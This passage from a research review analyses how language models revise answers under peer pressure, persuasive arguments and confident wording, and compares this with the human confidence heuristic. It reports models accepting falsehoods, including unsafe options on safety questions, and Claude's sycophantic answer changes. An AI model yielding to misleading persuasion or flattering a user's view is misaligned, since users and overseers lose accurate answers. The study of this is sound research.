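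A better comparison uses only the questions that the models first got wrong. They switched to the correct answer in 51.5% of cases when all six peers gave it, and to a wrong answer in 56.8% when all six gave that wrong answer. The second figure may be too low, because the experimenters picked the wrong option at random and must sometimes have picked the one the model had already chosen. Since the questions are the same, difficulty can't explain why the models were no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. This is unsurprising, because the peers gave them only the letter of an answer.

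This is evidence of weak discernment, but it doesn't show whether tone matters, because the peers' sentences came from the same set of templates in every condition. None of the sentences gave a reason.

The authority labels in the same experiment are closer to a test of a cue. Giving one of the six unanimous peers a title such as "team leader" raised harmful revision from 62.9% to 65.0% and beneficial revision from 51.5% to 54.0%. This left d′ almost unchanged and lowered c slightly, from −0.18 to −0.24. In another run, increasing the number of titled peers from one to five made models about 30 percentage points more likely to adopt their answer when it was right and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. The titles can't explain the whole rise, because the untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, and the titled peers therefore also went from a minority of one to a majority of five.

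Asking the models to reflect before settling on an answer instead raised their threshold for revision. Harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when peers were unanimously wrong, and beneficial revision fell from 52.7% to 33.4% when they were unanimously correct. The criterion rose from −0.21 to 0.33, while d′ rose only from −0.29 to −0.21.

### Corrective and misleading persuasion

Tests of discernment are fairer when peers give reasons. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced DuET-PD, in which a model answers a question and then faces three rounds of persuasion. The messages argue for the correct answer if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong answer if it was right. Each message states that "the correct answer is actually" the target, and all but the simplest type add an appeal, for example to evidence, experts or emotion. The questions come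 from MMLU-Pro and from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark where the correct option is the safe one.

| Reader and questions | Beneficial revision | Harmful revision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 85.3% | 51.1% | 1.02 | −0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, knowledge | 96.4% | 71.3% | 1.24 | −1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 98.7% | 96.7% | 0.41 | −2.03 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 26.3% | 12.5% | 0.52 | 0.89 |
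| GPT-4o-mini, safety | 63.7% | 24.4% | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 71.7% | 94.2% | −1.00 | −1.07 |

All nine models accepted more corrections than falsehoods on the knowledge questions, but five of the seven open models accepted more falsehoods than corrections on the safety questions. Tan and colleagues write that GPT-4o kept its correct answer in only 27.3% of cases on MMLU-Pro, but that figure is the share of all questions on which it was still right. It was right on 55.9% at first, so it kept about half of its correct answers.

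GPT-4o gives up fewer correct answers than GPT-4o-mini, which makes it look more robust, but it also accepts fewer corrections, and its d′ is lower on both kinds of question. Difficulty may explain some of this, since the questions GPT-4o gets wrong are probably harder than those GPT-4o-mini gets wrong.

Tan and colleagues found that evidence-based appeals persuaded the two GPT models more often than repeating the bare claim did, and suggest that these models can engage with the substance of an argument. But the appeals raised both beneficial revision, from 78.1% to 85.8%, and harmful revision, from 32.2% to 40.9%. The criterion fell from −0.16 to −0.42, while d′, which measures how well the models told true answers from false ones, rose only from 1.24 to 1.30. So the appeals mainly made the models more willing to switch, much as flawed reasoning did in *Challenging the Evaluator*. A language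 model wrote most of the appeals for both true and false answers, and a reader who can't look up a statistic is unlikely to spot an invented one.

For the open models, adding evidence to the bare claim slightly reduced persuasion. Appeals to positive emotion reduced it more, mostly for wrong answers. Harmful revision fell by 10.2 points and beneficial revision by 4.8.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist misleading messages. On the safety questions, the rate of harmful revision fell from 94.2% to 0.7%, but beneficial revision also fell, from 71.7% to 1.2%, so the model had learned to reject almost every message. When they also rewarded it for accepting corrections, the rates were 70.3% for beneficial revision and 14.0% for harmful revision, and d′ rose from −1.00 before training to 1.62. On the knowledge questions, d′ rose only from 0.41 to 0.62. This second form of training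 also raised the model's initial accuracy on the safety questions from 72% to 89%. The model may therefore have learned to recognise safe options, which would improve d′ on those questions without making it better at weighing arguments.

### Legal content and rhetorical form

DuET-PD varies the type of appeal but doesn't separate an argument's content from how well it is presented. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two using 15 legal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in every case, so competent lawyers could defend either side. Four models wrote arguments for both parties. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, each read one argument per side and picked a winner.

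Every advocate argued for both parties across the trials, so if skill made no difference, each should win half the time. The best advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of trials, depending on the judge. To find out why, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates either the facts of the case alone or the facts and a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If stronger advocates win by finding better legal points, the summary should help the weaker ones catch up.

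The summary helped a little. The advocates' identity mattered less with the summary in 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a more direct test, an advocate with the summary faced the same model without it. The version with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight results was significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate a 0.4% probability of getting eight wins out of eight by chance, but their calculation treats the pairings as independent when they share two advocates and the same 15 cases.

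Legal content therefore has a small effect here, but rhetoric doesn't necessarily account for the rest. A capable advocate may already find the main arguments from the facts, in which case the summary adds little. A capable advocate may also apply the same legal point to the facts more convincingly, which is a difference in substance. The number of arguments had no consistent effect either. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more arguments, in 55% to 59% of trials, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

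Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o's lowest, although the judge models found them the least persuasive. But the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are a poor measure of argument quality. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports a clearer gap between appeal and logic. Model set-ups took the top nine places for subjective appeal, but human debaters were much more competitive on logic.

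### Relevance, style and claims of rigour

An early study of models as readers found that style had little effect. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed each model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and counted how often its answer matched each passage. The models included LLaMA-2 Chat, GPT-4 and an early Claude.

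They then edited the passages and compared the effect of each edit with that of a trivial one, adding "Thanks for reading!". Edits to style, such as adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident, tended to have no effect or a slightly negative one. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made a passage substantially more convincing.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely on relevance and largely ignore style. But the line they added to increase relevance is also a cue, because it provides no evidence for either answer. The experiment shows that one cue mattered more than several others, but not how any of them compares with the quality of the evidence.

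*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and the reviews always included one that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the account that came with each recommendation, from none at all to eight steps, one of which claimed to have double-checked the requirement at issue. The accounts came from a template and sounded equally confident for right and wrong recommendations, so they gave no evidence of whether a recommendation was right. In half the runs, the researchers also labelled each review with the restaurant it described.

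The detailed accounts did not persuade the models to accept bad recommendations. The models rejected at least 99% of these on average, whatever the account. The accounts instead made them more suspicious of good recommendations. When the reviews had no labels, the models wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations with no account and 60% with the longest. The distance d′ changed little (2.42 and 2.68), while the criterion moved further towards rejection, from −0.94 to −1.58. (Chen and colleagues count rejecting a bad recommendation as a hit, so a negative c here means that the model rejects readily.)

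In their logistic model, each of the three steps from no account to the longest multiplied the odds of wrongly rejecting a good recommendation by 1.44, or by about 3 in total. Labelling the reviews, which made the evidence easier to use, multiplied the odds by 0.34, so the longest account cancelled roughly all of that benefit. The accounts may have backfired because the instructions told the models to act as independent reviewers and warned them that the assistant was sometimes wrong.

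The effect also varied by model. Without labels, the longest account raised wrongful rejections from 58% to 96% in Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 22% to 30% in one Claude Opus model and from 26% to 37% in the other.

### Where truth has an advantage

The best-known evidence that better persuasion can help a reader comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which Khan and colleagues had two models argue before a judge for rival answers to a question about a story. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could see only the debate. Model judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges 88%, compared with 60%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which they did without retraining, by picking the best of several drafts and by revising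 drafts after criticism.

This is consistent with the finding that readers readily accept wrong answers. A judge who hears both sides has to reject one, so a general readiness to agree favours neither. For an unbiased judge choosing between two answers, d′ is √2 × z(accuracy), or about 1.0 at 76% accuracy. If both debaters use the same assured tone, its effects should roughly cancel, leaving the side with better quotations at an advantage. Agarwal and Khanna, however, gave only the false side a forceful tone.

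*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether human judges assisted by a model do better when they also see arguments for both answers. When the model's own guess was wrong, judges who saw these arguments were more accurate than those who didn't, though this result was exploratory. The judges working with the model were not detectably more accurate than the model alone.

People may also learn to distrust a sender. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people followed deceptive models less often as they answered more questions, but kept following truthful ones at the same rate. A model that reads each message in a fresh conversation has no earlier experience with the sender.

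True answers have less of this protection when the debaters are also the judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) discusses a system in which debate made the models' judgments less robust. It offers three conjectures about the cause: a dominant tone, attachment to the first argument and the volume of redundant text.

### Why the results differ

Suttle and Lillis show that a model's susceptibility to persuasion depends heavily on whether it reads one side or both. When GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning read both sides, it was among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill, but not because its decisions were stable. Reversing the order of the parties changed 58% of its verdicts in one set of trials. When it read only an argument against its earlier decision, it changed its answer 82% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. A model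 can seem hard to persuade either because it judges the case for itself or because it can't tell which argument is better.

Showing a model its earlier decision could also matter more than the argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its answer in 11% of cases when it read the facts and the opposing argument in a fresh prompt. That rose to 55% when the conversation included its first decision and the argument came as the user's reply. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues had found that Gemma kept its earlier answers when it could see them. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which would have had less effect in the two-sided trials.

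A reader also needs some way to check what it reads. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o either good evidence or poor reasoning that still ended in the correct answer. The poor reasoning consisted of things like guesses and vague memories on science questions, and contained wrong steps on arithmetic problems.

| Model and questions | No evidence | Poor reasoning, correct answer | Good evidence |
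|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 67.0% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o, science | 73.0% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 7.8% | 84.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 24.0% | 54.0% | 97.0% |

On the science questions, a guess improved accuracy nearly as much as real evidence. On arithmetic, where a reader can check the steps, GPT-4o was right far less often when the steps were wrong, even though they ended in the correct answer. Presumably it detected an error and rejected the answer along with the reasoning. GPT-3.5 was much less sensitive to the errors. The GPT-4o results come from only 200 questions per set, but the 43-point gap is too large to be chance.

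This suggests that more capable models give the quality of the reasoning more weight when they can check it, but the gain from capability is less clear when they can't. On both kinds of question in the DuET-PD results, GPT-4o was harder to mislead than its smaller version, but also harder to correct.

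## The human confidence heuristic and how far the parallel goes

People also give more weight to speakers who sound sure, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This rule of thumb works only under certain conditions, so a comparison with models has to cover those conditions as well as the behaviour.

### When it makes sense to follow the surer person

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the confidence heuristic in 1995 as a game theory model. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains that it applies when two people want the same outcome but know different amounts about how to reach it. The model assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know, and that listeners find confident messages more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen showed that such a pair will reliably settle on the option best for both, even if neither can put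 their evidence into words.

Suppose Mia and Tom must each choose between two options, A and B. They each earn 40p if both choose the right one, 20p if both choose the wrong one, and nothing if they disagree. Mia is 90% sure of A, while Tom is 55% sure of B. If both are well calibrated and their evidence is independent, A is about 88% likely to be right. Agreeing on A then earns each of them 37.6p on average, compared with 22.4p for agreeing on B, so Tom should follow Mia even if he doesn't hear her reasons.

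The argument fails if the speaker wants something else. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will run well for another five years. A model that an experimenter has told to defend a wrong answer is in the dealer's position, but the prompt given to the model reading that answer usually presents it as a fellow participant.

### Does confidence carry knowledge in conversation?

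Pulford and colleagues ran three experiments with pairs of people and paid them by the rules in the example. In the first, each member of a pair saw a police-style composite picture and had to find the matching face among nine photos. One member's picture closely resembled a photo (strong evidence), and the other's resembled none of them (weak evidence). The partners could not see each other's pictures, but they could talk for up to two minutes before choosing separately. In the second and third experiments, participants matched geometric shapes by size instead of faces and had only two options.

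A pair may agree without any persuasion, so the table includes an estimate of how often both members would have chosen the target without talking. The estimate is the rate at which people working alone in pilot studies chose the target when given strong evidence, multiplied by the rate when given weak evidence.

| Experiment | Both choose target, estimate without talking | Both choose target after talking | Both choose the same other option | Disagree |
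|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: faces, 28 pairs | 5% | 60.9% | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| 2: shapes, 41 pairs | 48% | 85.8% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| 3: shapes, 39 pairs | 48% | 84.8% | 9.6% | 5.6% |

Pulford and colleagues conclude that the heuristic had a much larger effect with shapes. Compared with the estimates, talking added about 56 points with faces and 38 with shapes. Much of the difference therefore comes from how often two people agree by chance when there are only two options. In both tasks, the member with strong evidence usually prevailed.

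Participants with strong evidence were also more confident, by 11 to 16 points out of 100. This doesn't prove that their confidence persuaded their partners, because the researchers varied the evidence and let the participants choose their own words. In the first experiment, people described ears, hair and eyebrows at length, so their partners heard reasons as well as a tone. They also rated their confidence only after the discussion, so a rating could reflect a partner's agreement. Some exchanges do show people using the heuristic. One participant heard that the other was 75 to 80% sure and replied, "That's a lot higher than me, so let's go 7."

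The third experiment compared face-to-face conversation with instant messaging and found no significant difference in persuasion, so people don't need a voice or a face to coordinate in this way. Their messages often contained little more than a letter. Participants with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and those who did so more often also persuaded more often. Much of the information they exchanged therefore came from timing, a cue that is missing when all the models in a debate answer at once.

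The payments gave people another reason to yield. A participant who thought the partner was wrong could earn 20p by agreeing but nothing by refusing. Models that answer benchmark questions separately get no such reward for agreement.

### Preferring the overconfident adviser

The heuristic is less useful when speakers claim more certainty than they have. In three experiments by Price and Stone (2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They also believed that this adviser knew more and had been right more often, where being right meant giving a chance above 50% to stocks that rose and below 50% to those that fell. Stone said in a Wake Forest University announcement that people believe this "even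 when that is not the case". The adviser's confidence seems to have distorted how the students saw the adviser's record, which would keep the record from correcting their impression.

According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people inclined to reflective thinking see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers can also appear more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions, perhaps because variation suggests that they know which predictions are safe. A model that reports 100 for nearly every answer gives readers no such sign. But enjoying thinking may not be enough to make people less impressed by confidence, because in Price and Stone's third experiment the students who enjoyed it more had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser.

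Advisers have an incentive to exploit this preference. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice, and competition made them more overconfident. Preference training resembles such a market in that raters choose between competing chatbot answers. The resemblance is loose, though, because in the choices Zhou and colleagues analysed, raters favoured plain statements over explicit claims of certainty.

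### Exposed errors and unequal partners

Confidence can also hurt a speaker's credibility. In two experiments on testimony that Tenney and colleagues published in 2007, a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. After a mistake, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a more confident one. People were apparently judging calibration, or how well a witness's confidence matched their accuracy.

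This correction depends on people finding out about the mistake. *Cheap talk and credibility* reports that in one study, confident but inaccurate advisers received low credibility ratings, while accurate advisers gained from sounding confident. In another, people went back to trusting confidence when feedback was unavailable or costly. They were also less likely to check confident advice, so a confident tone can keep them from discovering that the advice is wrong.

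Even honest confidence has limits. In a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, pairs of people looked for a faint visual target and discussed their answers when they disagreed. Talking helped pairs whose eyesight for the task was similar. When it was very different, the pair did worse than its better member alone. The researchers explained this with a model in which both people report their confidence accurately and the pair weighs the two reports equally:

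s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2.

Here s is a person's sensitivity, which is higher when they can reliably detect smaller differences. Two people with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the pair reaches 0.92, which is worse than the better member alone. The pair beats its better member only if the other member has more than about 41% of that person's sensitivity. Something similar may happen when a strong model debates a weak one. On one mathematics benchmark, Phi-4 did better alone than in its debates with GPT-4o-mini. The formula assumes simple perceptual judgments, so it doesn't predict how large the loss would be in such debates.

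### Speaking time and the two routes to persuasion

MacLaren and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who spoke for longer in small groups were more likely to emerge as leaders, even after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender. This seems similar to the length effects in models, but naming someone as a leader is different from adopting their answer. Groups may also give more time to people they already respect. And in a group, talking for longer leaves others less time to speak, which isn't true of a model writing a long message.

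The elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes when such cues should matter. On its central route, people think through the arguments, so whether they change their minds depends on how good the arguments are. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. People are more likely to take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think about the message.

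Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested this in 1981 by giving students strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final exam and attributing them to an expert or a non-expert source. The strength of the arguments mattered more to students who might have to take the exam, and the source's expertise mattered more to students who would not. A test of tone in models should likewise vary both the tone and the strength of the arguments.

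The "ability" part of the theory has a plausible counterpart in models. GPT-4o, for example, was much better at rejecting flawed reasoning when it could check the steps. Motivation is harder to translate, because a longer reasoning trace may not reflect more careful thought. A model may write one after it has already settled on a peer's answer.

### Humans and models on the same arguments

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared people and models directly. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and mark the replies that change their view. Each pair had one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, each played the poster and judged whether a single reply had changed "their" view. The models' judgments differed from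 the real poster's in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then fitted one regression to the human outcomes and another to the models' judgments. The table shows the results for six features of the reply. An odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of the feature succeeded more often.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, humans | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
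| Length | 1.464 | 1.357 |
| External links | 1.156 | 1.111 |
| Words that differ from the post's | 1.148 | 0.912 |
| Definitive wording | 1.067 | 1.014 (not significant) |
| Lists or bullet points | 1.059 (borderline) | 1.052 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.025 (not significant) | 0.899 |

Definitive wording was associated with success among humans (q = 0.013, where q is a p-value adjusted for the number of tests) but not reliably among models (q = 0.48). The human effect is small, as its odds ratio of 1.067 would raise a 50% chance of success to 51.6%, while the odds ratio for length would raise it to 59.4%.

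Chen and colleagues conclude that assertive language affects people but not models. Their results don't fully support this, because an effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't establish a difference between the groups. If the two regressions are treated as independent, the q-values imply that the coefficients differ by about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. The measure of definitive wording is also crude, since it counts words such as "certainly" but also "nothing" and "anyone", which can appear in a tentative sentence. Nobody assigned the wording at random, so people who wrote definitively may also have had better arguments.

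The models' judgments are also closer to predictions of how a person would react than to measures of switching. A model that plays the poster has not formed the opinion it is supposed to defend, and it gives no answer of its own before reading the reply. Most of the opinions have no correct answer either, so the judgments can't separate harmful from beneficial revision. The judgments also depend heavily on the role. When the prompt asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more likely to miss replies that had succeeded. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, such misses rose from 8.0% to 38.2% of all judgments.

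### How people respond to confident models

Confident wording may affect how closely people check an answer more than whether they agree with it. In Park, Deng and colleagues' *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), 800 people each saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning had a gap, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers either rewrote the reasoning with markers such as "definitely" or "perhaps", or left its tone neutral.

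| Tone | Reported an error in the reasoning | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, but their agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues describe this as a drop in error detection. But their percentages seem to include flawless reasoning, where reporting an error is a false alarm, because they average 46%, which is close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds. A confident tone may therefore have made people less inclined to report errors without making them much worse at spotting them. The effect was strongest for reasoning with gaps, so some real errors did go unnoticed.

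Confident words may also have helped one model persuade people. In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people taking a quiz chose an answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 59.9% of the time when the persuader was a human who earned money for succeeding. Claude used words at the extreme of a scale, such as "absolutely" and "completely", more often than the humans did, and persuaders who used them more had more success. The researchers estimated that these words accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's 7.6-point advantage, or a fifth, using a mediation analysis, which multiplies the difference in word use by the link between word use and success.

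That estimate is exploratory, and it assumes that the words caused the success. A persuader may write "absolutely" when it has a good argument, in which case the estimate would attribute the argument's effect to the word. DeepSeek v3 used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Claude also hedged less than the human persuaders, but hedging had no detectable link with success.

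The model judges in EMBER showed almost the reverse pattern. They rated correct answers considerably lower when doubt was added, but no higher when certainty was added. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, since EMBER's judges graded finished answers and the quiz takers were in a conversation. Still, saying only that both respond to confidence would hide how different the two patterns are.

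### Where the conditions differ

A human adviser who is confidently wrong risks losing clients or friends. That threat is often weak, and Van Zant (2021) notes that many researchers attribute overconfident advice partly to people who fail to hold their advisers accountable. A model usually loses nothing during a debate if its "definitely" is wrong, and its tone mostly reflects earlier training that penalised doubt. Developers can discourage overconfidence by rewarding calibrated scores in training, as Zhu and colleagues did, but a reader can't assume that the sender was trained this way.

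People can also remember who misled them, but they need feedback to do it well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser, usually a model, that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust the model that was always wrong.

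In the first experiment, even after feedback showed that a model had just been wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded 61% of participants on a question they had been unsure about, when about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance. The results also did not support Jones and colleagues' prediction, based on the elaboration likelihood model, that an unreliable adviser would make people think harder and so give true answers more of an advantage.

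A model that starts each question with an empty conversation has no record of the sender. If the software supplies one, the model can use it, as Batra and colleagues' readers did. Whether the model has such a record is therefore partly up to whoever builds the system.

Access to evidence is perhaps the most important difference. Pulford and colleagues' participants could not see each other's pictures, so they could learn something from a partner's confidence that they had no other way to learn. In most debates between models, every agent has the same question in its prompt. The sender may have found a better line of reasoning, but it has no private facts, and the reader can examine the reasoning. The case for deferring is stronger when one agent has searched documents that another hasn't seen. Even then, Gong and colleagues' readers sometimes gave up answers they could support with their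 own evidence.

Similar models are also likely to make the same mistakes. If two people are equally good at a task and the errors in their judgments have a correlation of ρ, averaging their judgments multiplies their sensitivity by

√(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)).

The factor is 1.41 when errors are independent, as in Bahrami and colleagues' model, but it falls to 1.15 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.03 at 0.9. A second confident copy of the same model may therefore add very little. Different models may also make correlated errors. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the human posters. People share errors too, but they at least draw on different experiences.

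### The same behaviour from different causes

Suppose that a person and a model both switch to an answer because it comes with "definitely". The person may have inferred that the speaker knows something. The model could have made a similar inference, but it could also be continuing a pattern from its training text, in which people often give way to confident speakers. Or training may have taught it to agree with whatever it reads in a user's message. Hu and Qu's results are a warning here, because their models adopted answers from text that had no speaker. No belief about a speaker's knowledge is needed to explain that. (The human cause isn't settled either. Thomas and McFadyen called matching one's confidence to one's knowledge a social norm, while Pulford and colleagues think it may be automatic or even instinctive.)

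Tenney and colleagues' design could separate some of these explanations. A model would first read several answers from two senders, along with the correct answers. Both senders would be wrong equally often, but the first would have stated its wrong answers confidently and the second would have hedged them. Each would then say "definitely" when answering a new question. A model that treats confidence as a sign of knowledge should give the word less weight when it comes from the first sender. If the model discounts both senders equally, it is tracking accuracy and ignoring calibration. If it discounts neither, it is probably persuaded by the word itself, or simply by the answer that comes with it.
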